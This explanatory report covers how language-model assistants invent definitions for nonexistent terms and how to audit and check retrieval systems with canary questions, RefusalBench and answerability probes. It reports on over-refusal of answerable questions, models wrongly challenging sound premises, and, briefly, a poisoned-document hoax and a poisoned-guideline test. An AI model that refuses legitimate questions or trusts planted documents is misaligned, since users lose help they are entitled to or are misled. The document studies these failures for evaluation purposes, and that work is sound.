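The study's hallucination rate also combines two faults. If a note gives a patient's serum neurostatin level, a reply that repeats the level as a finding is faithful to the note. A reply that explains what neurostatin measures has invented a definition, because the note doesn't contain one. A grounding check should catch only the second reply.

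The rate also doesn't reflect how much harm a reply could do. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, audited five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. They point out that a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol each count as one error, though a clinician who acted on them would do different things. They therefore sort the errors by severity. In the vignettes, this would separate a reply that mentions neurostatin in passing from one that changes a patient's treatment because of it.

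### Does medical wording make a false claim more convincing?

Mahmud Omar, who led these studies, has also offered an explanation for bixonimania. He says models hallucinate more when a text looks professional and reads as though a doctor wrote it. His explanation draws on a larger study by his group, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. That study covers false medical claims in general, so most of its material is less closely related to invented terms than the vignettes are.

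The researchers tested 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports nine models and over a million prompts, and neither account explains the difference. The false claims appeared in hospital discharge notes, simulated vignettes and social media posts. To create the discharge notes, the researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real summaries. One fabricated recommendation was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

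The number of prompts makes the study sound larger than it is. Each text had a neutral version and ten others, each adding a different kind of bad argument. If every model received all eleven versions, the 3.4 million prompts would come from about 15,000 different texts.

Science-Based Medicine reports that the neutral prompts asked the model to identify misinformation or fabricated content. That makes the test easier than ordinary use, because a doctor who asks for a summary of a note doesn't warn the model that part of it may be false. Without that hint, the models would probably miss at least as many planted recommendations.

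Models accepted false claims more readily from discharge notes than from social media. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, concludes that "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the notes and posts differed in more than style. Whatever the wording, a single false line in a long, otherwise genuine hospital note may be harder to notice than a false claim that is the whole subject of a post. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to write the same claim in both styles and keep the surrounding text the same length.

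The versions with bad arguments come closer to that, because they change how a claim is presented while keeping the claim. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most of them made models less likely to accept it. Perhaps an obviously bad argument makes a claim look suspicious. The exceptions in the pooled results were appeals to authority, such as crediting the claim to a senior doctor, and slippery-slope arguments, which predict a chain of ever worse consequences. Both raised acceptance. The result for appeals to authority is better evidence that apparent authority matters than the comparison between notes and posts. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims.

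None of these experiments reproduces the bixonimania case, in which chatbots apparently found the false document themselves. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* is closer to retrieval. For each of 500 clinical vignettes, the model receives an authentic excerpt from a medical guideline and an altered one, and must choose the more trustworthy. But the model can always compare the fake with a genuine text, and no genuine text about bixonimania existed. A controlled version of the hoax would need invented diseases, some described in a fake blog post, some in a fake paper and some nowhere, with the documents kept in a private collection so that no patient finds them. It would also need real diseases with equally little documentation, to test whether a model that learns to distrust the fakes still believes the first report of a real disease.

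## How can a retrieval-augmented assistant be audited for unsupported answers?

An auditor who chooses an assistant's documents knows what they contain and can make sure that none of them presents an invented disease as real. The auditor can then ask a question that the documents don't answer, which auditors call a canary question. Any answer the assistant gives is a grounding violation.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used canary questions to audit three commercial assistants in August 2026.

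### One set of documents for three products

Do Rosario and colleagues took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a public test with checked answers. They collected one web page per question and uploaded the same 1,000 pages to three products:

- OpenAI's file search, running GPT-5.4
- Google's File Search, running Gemini 3 Flash
- CustomGPT.ai's assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.6

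GPT-5.4 also answered without any documents, as a baseline. Each system answered every question three times, each in a fresh session, with reasoning off or set as low as the product allowed.

The collected page contained the answer for 982 questions but turned out to lack it for the other 18. The researchers kept those 18 pages instead of replacing them and used the corresponding questions as canaries.

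A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, sorted the replies into attempts and abstentions. Three larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash) then compared each attempt with the right answer, with the product's name hidden, and the majority verdict counted. All three agreed on 98.9% of 11,080 attempts. The whole campaign cost under $900 in fees, so a company could afford to repeat it.

The score for each product is

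Q = Pr[correct] − 4 Pr[wrong]

which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule with k = 4 and so a confidence threshold of 80%. Do Rosario and colleagues add a special rule for canaries: any answer costs four points, even a true one.

Gemini's score shows how the two rules combine. It answered 96.8% of questions correctly and 3.0% wrongly, which gives 0.968 − 4 × 0.030 = 0.848. But 33 of its correct answers were to canaries. Changing each of those from +1 to −4 removes 165 points over 3,000 answers, or 0.055 per answer, which leaves a Q of 0.793.

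| System | Correct, all questions (%) | Correct when it answered (%) | Declined (%) | Canaries answered (%) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8 | 98.0 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8 | 97.0 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6 | 97.5 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4, no documents | 28.6 | 34.0 | 16.0 | – | −1.933 |

Having documents made by far the largest difference. The three products differed by only one point in accuracy on attempted answers, but the share of canaries they answered ranged from 16.7% to 98.1%. A buyer who compared only the first column would choose Gemini, which answered 53 of its 54 canary trials.

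The three products gave 74 canary answers, and 29 (39%) were false, compared with 2% to 3% of attempted answers overall. Canaries made up 1.8% of Gemini's questions but accounted for 20 of its 90 wrong answers. Results would probably be worse on private documents such as contracts, according to do Rosario and colleagues, because parametric knowledge rarely contains the right answer, but they did not test this.

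A low canary rate is hard to interpret without the rate of over-abstention, because an assistant that declined every question would answer no canaries. It would also have a Q of 0, well above the baseline's. The paper's counts imply that CustomGPT.ai declined about 10% of the questions its documents could answer, while OpenAI declined about 2%. OpenAI has the higher Q because it declined nearly as many canaries with about a fifth of the over-abstention.

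### How the penalty changes the ranking

The four-point penalty for a wrong answer is a matter of judgment, so Do Rosario and colleagues recalculated Q with other penalties.

| System | k = 1 (50% confidence) | k = 2 (67%) | k = 4 (80%) | k = 9 (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

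Each extra point of penalty lowers Gemini's score by about 0.041 and CustomGPT.ai's by about 0.024. Gemini starts ahead because it answers more questions correctly, but CustomGPT.ai overtakes it at a penalty of about 5.6, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 85%. A company might reasonably prefer Gemini for suggesting recipes and CustomGPT.ai for giving drug doses. But the gap between them at a penalty of k = 4 is not statistically significant, and OpenAI's lead over Gemini narrowly misses significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

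OpenAI ranks first at every penalty in the table, which Do Rosario and colleagues present as a sign that the result is robust. But at k = 1 its lead depends on the special rule for canaries. If true answers to canaries kept their point, Gemini would lead by 0.938 to 0.929, and the two would be almost level at k = 2. Whether a true but unsupported answer deserves a penalty depends on what the assistant is for. A law firm that needs every statement traced to a document would want the penalty, while someone using a general search tool might be glad of the answer. An auditor can report Q with and without the canary rule and let the buyer decide which applies.

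### Tracing a failure to its cause

A retrieval-augmented assistant can give a wrong answer because the search missed the right passage, the model misused a passage it had, or the product answered when it should have declined. An auditor needs to see what the search returned to tell these causes apart. CustomGPT.ai returns its citations and Gemini shows whether it received any passages, but OpenAI's product provides nothing comparable, so its failures can't be traced this way.

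CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times when its documents contained the answer. In 258 of those cases it returned no citations, so retrieval had apparently missed the relevant page, and declining was a sensible response to an empty search. The other 31 abstentions came with citations and may have been over-cautious.

Gemini received passages on practically every request and almost always answered. (The paper reports two abstentions in one place and four in another, and the 0.2% in the table implies about six, but all of these are close to zero.) Do Rosario and colleagues describe this as a policy, not a defect, which suggests a deliberate choice. But they had instructed Gemini to answer from the documents and given it wording for declining, so its canary answers look at least as much like a failure to follow that instruction.

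Excluding canaries, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini gave 70. Of these, 98% and 100% respectively had sources attached, so a check that only required a citation would have caught almost none of them. The search can return sources that don't contain the answer. In pilot runs, the researchers read the retrieved passages and found the right answer in them for a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures, so better retrieval would not have fixed those.

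Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, provide a more detailed list of faults. They describe 16 types, grouped by the stage that causes them. Five of them bear directly on questions about missing or invented things:

| Stage | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking (cutting documents into passages) | Overchunking | The cut removes the sentence naming a firm's new booking platform, so the assistant replies that the documents don't specify it |
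| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | A question concerns two companies, but every passage is about one of them |
| Reranking (sorting the passages again) | Low precision | Irrelevant passages mention New York, so the assistant replies that a firm trades on the New York Stock Exchange |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The documents don't mention fundraising in December 2018, so the assistant replies that the firm raised nothing |
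| Generation | Parametric overreliance | The documents don't give a firm's liabilities, so the assistant works out a figure from general financial knowledge |

The last three examples would look the same in a canary audit, since each answers a question that the documents can't settle. They need different repairs, and an auditor has to read the passages and the reply together to tell which repair each one needs. The fundraising example also shows the risk of overcorrecting, because an assistant trained to deny things it can't find could make the same mistake about a real dishwasher feature.

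Leung and colleagues also built an automatic classifier for these errors. Of 832 wrong answers to English questions about finance, law and medicine, it classified only six as abstention failure and four as parametric overreliance. These counts are not very reliable, because the classifier matched human annotators on the responsible stage in 57.8% of cases and on the type of error in 40.3%. The list is more useful as a checklist for human auditors.

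They then improved the chunking and passed more passages to the model, which cut the wrong answers from 832 to 534. The number labelled as fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. The classifier is so unreliable that the rise may not be real, but there is no sign that better search reduced fabrication. Their list excludes faults in the documents, so it does not cover an answer that faithfully repeats a fake paper on bixonimania.

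### What 18 canaries can establish

All three people who ran the canary audit work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They released their logs so that others can recalculate every figure. Their own product does not rank first on Q, but it has the lowest canary rate, which is the measure they introduced.

The products also received different instructions. The researchers sent OpenAI's and Google's products a message with instructions to rely on the documents and on how to decline. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such a message with each request, and the researchers found out only afterwards that their product had never received it. They argue that this put their product at a disadvantage, which seems right, since it declined most often without being told to. The comparison is still between one product as sold and two that follow a researcher's prompt. Google's product also ran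 a Flash model with minimal reasoning because of limits on the researchers' account, so the 98.1% applies to that configuration and may not hold for Google's stronger models.

The judges are a smaller concern because the canary rate does not depend on them. Each comes from the maker of a model under test, and restoring one judge's missing votes in one repeat reversed 12 grades, ten of them in favour of CustomGPT.ai. The canary rate depends on the small model that separated attempts from abstentions, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for it. A reply such as "My documents don't cover this, but it was probably 1987" could easily be classified as either.

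The canaries were not designed but are simply the questions whose web pages happened to omit the answer, so they may concern unusually obscure facts. Although Do Rosario and colleagues say they verified that the answers were absent from the whole collection, they describe checking only the page collected for each question, and another of the 999 pages could contain the answer.

The canary questions are also about real people, places and events, so each has a true answer. The audit therefore tests whether an assistant stays within its documents, which is only part of the problem with invented terms. An assistant that declines to give a real chemist's birthday could still explain how to turn on Quiet Rinse.

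**Why 54 trials are not 54 observations.** Each product faced 18 canaries three times, and the paper calculates its confidence intervals as if these were 54 separate questions. Asking the same question again adds little if the product nearly always does the same thing, and here only about 1% to 3% of outcomes changed between repeats. A standard formula gives the effective number of observations for n questions asked m times each:

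effective number = n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between repeats of one question. With ρ = 0, the 18 canaries would count as 54 observations. With ρ = 0.9 they count as about 19, and with ρ = 1 as 18.

The paper's 95% interval for CustomGPT.ai, 9.0% to 28.7%, is based on nine answers in 54 trials. Counted by question instead of by trial, the result is three out of 18, and the interval widens to about 6% to 39%. OpenAI's rate corresponds to four questions out of 18, and Do Rosario and colleagues point out that no test can distinguish four from three. Their main contrast still holds, because Gemini answered every canary at least twice in three attempts, and the 95% interval for 18 out of 18 is entirely above 80%.

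In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 tasks in simulated business software, such as changing a hotel booking, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. Treating all 10,140 attempts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 points, but the paper reports 1.9 points after accounting for the grouping of attempts by task. Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time and failed 106 every time, so most of the repeats added no new information.

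**How many canaries a low rate needs.** Suppose a vendor claims that its assistant answers fewer than 1% of canaries. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no violation on n different questions would be 0.99ⁿ. An auditor who wants that chance below 5% needs

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n ≥ 299

To show with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 different questions with no violations, or 473 with one. A perfect result on 18 canaries would be compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

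Even a test of 299 questions is hard to pass. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.5% satisfies the vendor's claim, but it would commit at least one violation, and so fail, more than three-quarters of the time. At rates this low, mistakes by the model that labels the replies matter as much as the assistant's own, so a person has to read every apparent violation.

### Damaging the evidence on purpose

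An auditor can also start with a question the documents answer, then alter the question or the documents until the answer is no longer supported. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) does this systematically, using 176 instructions for introducing six kinds of defect at three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a careful reader could still answer the question, so a model that declines is over-abstaining. At the other two, the model should decline and give the right reason.

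One original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The edited version asks only about "the company", and the passage now also mentions the Dutch East India Company.

Four language models made the edits, and an edit survived only if all four approved it. An expert checked 180 edits from each of the two resulting tests and accepted 93.1% in the first and 88.3% in the second. The first test supplies one passage per question, and the second ten, some of them irrelevant. Both tests started from questions that leading models had answered correctly before the edits, so the difficulty of those questions is unlikely to explain the failures.

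The table gives average percentages over the models tested. "Answered" means the model answered when it should have declined, and "named" means it declined and identified the defect.

| Defect | Example | Answered, one passage | Named, one passage | Answered, ten passages | Named, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Asks about a firm's nonexistent Mars division | 4.3 | 53.2 | 11.9 | 53.3 |
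| Missing information | The passage omits the chief executive's name | 11.5 | 88.1 | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10M and $12M | 12.3 | 82.7 | 44.2 | 42.2 |
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could be an animal or sports gear | 50.1 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Wrong level of detail | Asks for a city's average income, given two salaries | 5.7 | 7.6 | 52.8 | 2.7 |
| Opinion wanted, facts given | Asks which painting is more beautiful, given their sizes | 9.5 | 49.5 | 33.3 | 26.1 |

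Muhamed and colleagues emphasise that no model did well on refusal accuracy, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines for the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result with one passage, 73.0%, but it was also the judge for that test. It fell to 36.1% with ten passages, where DeepSeek-R1 had the best result, 47.4%. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

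Refusal accuracy on false premises is low mostly because models give the wrong reason for refusing. They declined about 96% of these questions with one passage and 88% with ten, higher rates than for any other defect in the second test. With one passage, they cited missing information as the reason on 40.2% of false-premise questions.

When a question uses an invented term, "missing information" may be a more accurate reason for refusing to answer than "false premise". RefusalBench defines a false premise as one that the passages contradict, but the dishwasher manual doesn't mention Quiet Rinse. An auditor who required the assistant to deny that Quiet Rinse exists would be rewarding a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

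The prompt probably also contributed to the high rate of declining, because it let every model either answer or give one of several refusal codes. Like the status line for failed tools, these codes give the model an alternative to answering, which a customer's question about Quiet Rinse wouldn't include.

The models also refused many questions that remained answerable, an average of 34% with one passage and 46% with ten. In the one-passage test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions but refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Across models, the rates of wrongly refusing and wrongly answering were strongly negatively correlated (−0.78), so a low rate of one often accompanies a high rate of the other.

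### Whose sentences an audit labels

Li and colleagues audited conversations for grounding, including some with newer models such as Claude Opus 5. Of the 19,390 messages, 6.33% contained an unsupported claim or a contradiction. The rate was 1.71% for Claude Opus 5 and 23.88% for GPT-5.2.

Those messages came from GPT-5.4 mini, which played the customer in every test conversation. The audit labels the customer's messages, so the 23.88% reflects how often the simulated customer said unsupported things while talking to GPT-5.2. Some assistants may have asked for details that the customer did not have. The figures don't show how often Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.2 makes things up.

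The audit's method is still useful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each labelled every message independently, then debated the ones they disagreed on. Two people then read 60 messages labelled "ungrounded" and 60 labelled "grounded", without knowing which were which. Both confirmed all 60 "grounded" labels, but one confirmed only 30 of the "ungrounded" labels and the other only 32. About half of the "ungrounded" labels from these two strong models were therefore false alarms.

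Correcting for false alarms would roughly halve the rate, to a little over 3%, but missed cases could raise it again. A check of 60 "grounded" messages found no errors, yet up to 6% of all 18,106 such messages could still be misjudged. The true rate could therefore be about 3% to 9%. An auditor who checks only the flagged replies will find the false alarms but can't tell how many violations the judge missed.

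An audit for false premises also has to exclude the user's words from the evidence. Li and colleagues accept anything said earlier in the conversation as evidence, including the assistant's own statements, so an invented fact passes as grounded when the customer repeats it. If an audit of an assistant used the same rule, a customer's question about Quiet Rinse would count as evidence that it exists.

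### A small worked audit

Suppose the dishwasher manufacturer wants to know whether its help assistant invents features. The design below is an illustration, and its results are made up.

The auditor collects 300 real feature names from across the product range and invents 300 more by recombining pieces of real names, as PhantomBench does. The auditor then checks the invented names against a complete feature list for each relevant product to confirm that they don't exist.

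Next, the auditor makes two copies of the manuals, one omitting everything about half of the real features and the other omitting everything about the rest. The assistant answers questions about every real feature using each copy in turn, so each feature is missing once and present once. Because the two conditions use the same names, differences between obscure and familiar features can't explain the results. The invented names are in neither copy, so the auditor splits the questions about them between the two.

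Each name goes into two questions:

- Presupposing: "What does Quiet Rinse do on my D40?"
- Open: "Does the D40 have a feature called Quiet Rinse, and if so, what does it do?"

Unlike PhantomBench's existence and meaning questions, both ask for the same information, and only the first assumes that the feature exists.

The audit has 1,800 questions in total. The auditor sorts the replies into supported answers, unsupported answers, flagged guesses, reports of no record and flat denials. People check a sample from every category. Whether a feature is invented or just missing from the manuals, the ideal reply is "I can't find that in the manuals I have."

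| Names (300 in each row) | What the auditor counts | Presupposing question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Unsupported answers | 72 (24%) | 18 (6%) |
| Real but missing | Unsupported answers | 120 (40%) | 114 (38%) |
| Real and present | Questions declined | 15 (5%) | 15 (5%) |

For invented names, the presupposing and open questions are meant to differ only in whether they assume the name is real, so the gap between 24% and 6% measures how readily the assistant accepts a false premise. Both columns use the same 300 names, so the auditor should compare the two answers for each name. If the assistant invented a use for 57 names only when the question presupposed they were real, and for three only when it didn't, the wording clearly affects the answers.

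For real names, the comparison is between features present in the manuals and features missing from them. An assistant that relied on the manuals would answer questions about the present features and report no record of the missing ones. This one still answered 40% of the presupposing questions about missing features. Since the manuals don't cover those features, the answers must come from parametric knowledge or a misreading of other passages. Asking the same model without any documents would help to separate the two. The audit by Do Rosario and colleagues makes the same comparison, but with different questions in each group, and it has no counterpart to the row for invented names.

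An audit can **compare invented features with real ones missing from the documents**, using the same question wording for both. The documents give the assistant no reason to treat the two differently, but with the open question it answered for 38% of missing features and only 6% of invented ones. It was apparently relying on its own memory of which features exist. That memory protects it against most invented names but would fail for a real feature launched after its training. If the assistant often says that a missing feature does not exist, it has the opposite fault of treating a failed search as proof.

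**Declined questions about features that are present** are over-abstentions, and the retrieved passages show where they came from. If the search failed to retrieve the passage describing the feature for 11 of the 15 questions, it needs improvement. For the other four, the assistant had the answer and declined anyway, so the model or its instructions are too cautious.

If the assistant invents no definitions for 300 made-up names, the true rate of invented definitions would be below 1%, at 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to names made by recombining pieces of real ones. Customers probably make different mistakes, such as misremembering a feature from their old dishwasher, so a second batch of names taken from the help desk's records would also be worth testing.

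## Can a check before or after the answer catch the false premise?

An audit can show the dishwasher manufacturer that its assistant invents features, but it won't stop the assistant from inventing one for the next customer. To prevent that, the assistant needs an answerability check, a separate step that judges whether the available evidence is enough to answer the question. The check can run before the model answers, when it can examine only the question, or afterwards, when it can also examine the answer. In both cases it can let an invented definition through or block a good answer, and several published results look much better if we count only the first kind of mistake.

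### Checking the premise against a store of facts

Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, describe a check that runs before the answer:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the question as a logical form, which consists of a relation and the things it connects. "Was *The Return of the King* nominated for the Academy Award for Best Director?" becomes Nominated(*The Return of the King*, Academy Award for Best Director).
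2. A search looks for the closest match in a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples, such as (*The Dark Knight*, award received, 81st Academy Awards).
3. A language model reads the match and the logical form, and answers yes or no to whether the question contains a false premise.
4. If the answer is yes, the system adds a note to the user's question saying that it contains a false premise. The model that writes the reply sees both.

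Their main test uses yes-or-no questions about films, plays and television, such as whether Hercules is a cast member of *The Return of the King*. The table gives the share of false and sound questions that each version of the check flagged. The graph search, G-retriever, returns a connected piece of the graph instead of a single triple.

| Version of the check | False questions flagged (%) | Sound questions flagged (%) |
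|---|---|---|
| No search, model asked directly | 44.4 | 26.7 |
| Single triple, original question | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Single triple, logical form | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| Graph search, original question | 88.9 | 13.3 |
| Graph search, logical form | 94.4 | 0.95 |

The last row is impressive, but the percentages appear to come from only 90 questions with false premises and 15 with sound ones. One false alarm in 15 would be 6.7%, so the 0.95% must be a mistake, perhaps from dividing by all 105 questions. Even with no false alarms on 15 sound questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%.

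Qin and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 105 questions to be longer and more like what a user would type. On these, the best version of the check flagged 97.8% of the questions with false premises but also 53.3% of the sound ones. Help desks get longer questions like these, and a check that flags half of the sound ones would be unusable there.

The note modestly improved the final answers, raising average accuracy across six models from 88.9% with no check to 92.1%. Accuracy fell to about 86% when the models received the retrieved facts without a verdict. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a model that answered "no" to every question would score 85.7%. The dataset includes six altered versions of each sound question, so about six in seven questions have a false premise.

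A plain warning that the question might contain a false premise raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 83.8% to 92.4%, the same gain as the full pipeline produced. The warning helped the other models little or not at all, and lowered Qwen 2.5's score by almost six points.

A more basic reason we can learn little about invented terms from the test is that its false questions combine two things people have heard of. The correct reply to them is also simply "no", as it is when we ask whether an invented term exists. "How do I turn on Quiet Rinse?" can't be answered with a "no".

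The pipeline would turn that question into something like HasFeature(D40, Quiet Rinse), and the search might return a triple about the night programme. That triple doesn't rule out Quiet Rinse, so the verdict depends on whether the checking model treats a missing fact as a false one. It apparently did in one of the paper's examples, which asked whether *The Dark Knight* had received the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. The search returned the triple about the 81st Academy Awards. A film can win at both, but the system still flagged the premise, which was in fact false.

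Treating a missing fact as false works only if the database is complete, as the manufacturer's list of features is. A database can also contain false information, and a check against one that included the fake papers on bixonimania would wrongly confirm that the disease exists.

### Asking whether the thing exists first

The simplest check needs no database. The assistant asks the model whether the term is real, and asks for a definition only if the answer is yes. An invented definition gets through only if the model wrongly says that the term exists and then also defines it, so

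P(both steps fail) ≤ the smaller of P(existence step fails) and P(meaning step fails)

We can use Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench rates to work out what this guarantees. The table also shows what would happen if the two failures were independent, so that a wrong answer to one question did not make a wrong answer to the other more likely.

| Model and names | Existence step fails (%) | Meaning step fails (%) | Both, if independent (%) | Both, at most (%) |
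|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, terms | 2.42 | 41.01 | 0.99 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, terms | 2.83 | 35.00 | 0.99 | 2.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, entities | 29.33 | 28.59 | 8.39 | 28.59 |

For GPT-OSS, the check would remove at least 94% of the invented definitions, however the two failures are related. Counting the model's unfinished answers as wrong would raise the ceiling to about 4.5%, still far below 41%. The check seems worthwhile, since it adds only one short question.

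For Gemini on entities, the check is not guaranteed to remove any inventions. It removes none if the same names fool the model at both steps, and about 70% if the failures are independent. I expect a result between the two but closer to none, because a name like "Polish Amarante municipal election" sounds real however we ask about it.

The result could be slightly worse than with no check. The calculation assumes that the assistant requests the meaning in a fresh session, as in the benchmark. In the same conversation, the model's answer that the thing exists would already be in the context, and the model may go on to describe everything it accepted as real. The maximum would then be 29.33%, compared with the 28.59% that Gemini reached without the check.

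The guarantee also covers only invented terms. Models tend to abstain on rare real terms much as they do on invented ones, so the existence step will reject some real terms. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a help desk's questions name something invented and that the check wrongly rejects 5% of real names. With GPT-OSS's rates, the check would prevent about eight invented definitions in every 1,000 questions and block 49 questions about real things. It would be worthwhile only if an invented definition did more harm than about six unnecessary refusals.

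Much of that loss comes from treating "no" as a reason to refuse. The assistant could instead use the result to reword its reply, for example by saying that it doesn't recognise the saying about the badger and then offering a guess. The 49 customers with real questions would get a more hesitant answer, which is a much smaller loss than getting no answer.

### A doubtful answer and a question with no answer

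Another possible check is the model's confidence. A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and a low average suggests that the probability was spread over several alternatives. This should help with an obscure birthday, where many dates are about equally likely. It may not help with an invented definition, because each word of a plausible definition is likely given the words before it.

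Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, the test sorted the same set of questions into ones it answered correctly, ones it answered wrongly, and ones that have no answer. Many of the last kind are philosophical. Wagner then compared the model's confidence with the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to detect unanswerable questions from the model's internal state. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units:

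| Question | Confidence in the answer | Probe's answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from the rest but can't distinguish a wrong answer from a question with no answer. The probe can make that distinction but can't separate right answers from the rest. Judging that an answer is probably wrong is therefore different from judging that a question has no answer, and an assistant that declines below a single confidence cutoff makes only the first judgment.

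The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we pick one question at random from each group, the AUROC is the probability that the score ranks the two in the right order. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across the five models, confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, and the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

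Wagner shows that the probe's result is partly an artefact. A classifier that used only the words of the question, and no language model, reached 0.87, because philosophical questions use different words from factual ones. Wagner ran a fairer test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". About a quarter of CREPE's questions rest on a false presupposition, and Wagner took 500 that do and 500 that don't.

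| What the check looked at | AUROC on CREPE, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| The model's reply when asked if the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words of the question | 0.59 |
| Internal state, by probe | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe is still the best of these, but 0.7 is a weak signal. When Wagner set the probe's cutoff so that the 7B and 8B models answered fewer than 15% of false-premise questions, they could answer only about a quarter of the sound ones.

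Invented names may be easier to catch than the false premises on Reddit. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 2B, Wagner asked about made-up countries and prominent real ones, and ordinary confidence separated them with an AUROC of 0.90. The model's confidence seems to drop when it recognises a name as fictional, which fits the research on features for unfamiliar names. But famous countries are the easiest comparison. On a set of questions about capitals that varied only the place, the same model's confidence was almost useless for detecting the unknown cases (AUROC 0.55). A help desk has to distinguish invented features from obscure real ones, so an AUROC of 0.90 is unlikely there.

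### When premise checking backfires

The middle rows of the CREPE table suggest that telling a model to look for false premises won't work well, and Wagner tested this in a pilot. Llama 3.1 8B answered 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When also told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions. In one reply it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic.

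Qwen 2.5 7B did even worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made both models object more often but did little to help them distinguish false premises from sound ones.

Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions should get the instruction. The table compares this with giving the instruction to the same share of questions (35%) at random.

| Who gets the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises challenged (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: sound questions challenged (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: false (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: sound (%) |
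|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| A random 35% | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| The 35% the probe finds most doubtful | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

The paper reports that the probe roughly triples the precision of the challenges. Precision normally means the share of challenges that are justified, and by that measure Llama's rises from 56% to 75%. Both figures depend on the test having equal numbers of false-premise and sound questions. If only a quarter of questions have a false premise, as in CREPE as a whole, precision rises from about 30% to 50%, so half of the challenges would still be to sound questions.

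The same arithmetic helps explain why a plain warning did no worse in the yes-or-no test by Qin and colleagues. The test had six false questions for every sound one, so objecting too readily lowers a model's score very little.

When a model challenges a false premise, its correction also has to be true. An automatic comparison with the annotators' corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. Some of the rest were probably correct but worded differently, while in others the model replaced a false premise with a false correction. Wagner doesn't claim that any of this holds for much larger models, which may be better at judging premises when asked.

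An assistant that can read both signals can set a separate cutoff for each and answer only when the question looks answerable and the answer looks right. Wagner required Llama 3.1 8B to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and give at most half of the wrong answers it otherwise would. Under these limits, the model kept 75% of its correct answers with two cutoffs and 31% with a confidence cutoff alone. The idea is sensible, but the test set contained only 16 correct answers, so these percentages represent 12 answers and five answers.

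### A good score with a bad cutoff

A check needs a score and a cutoff below which the assistant declines. On new questions, the score can still separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones even when the old cutoff no longer does. Suppose that answerable development questions score 0.7 to 0.9 and unanswerable ones 0.1 to 0.2, so the developer sets the cutoff at 0.5. On another company's documents, answerable questions score 0.3 to 0.4 and unanswerable ones 0.05 to 0.1. Every answerable question still scores above every unanswerable one, which gives an AUROC of 1, but the assistant now declines everything.

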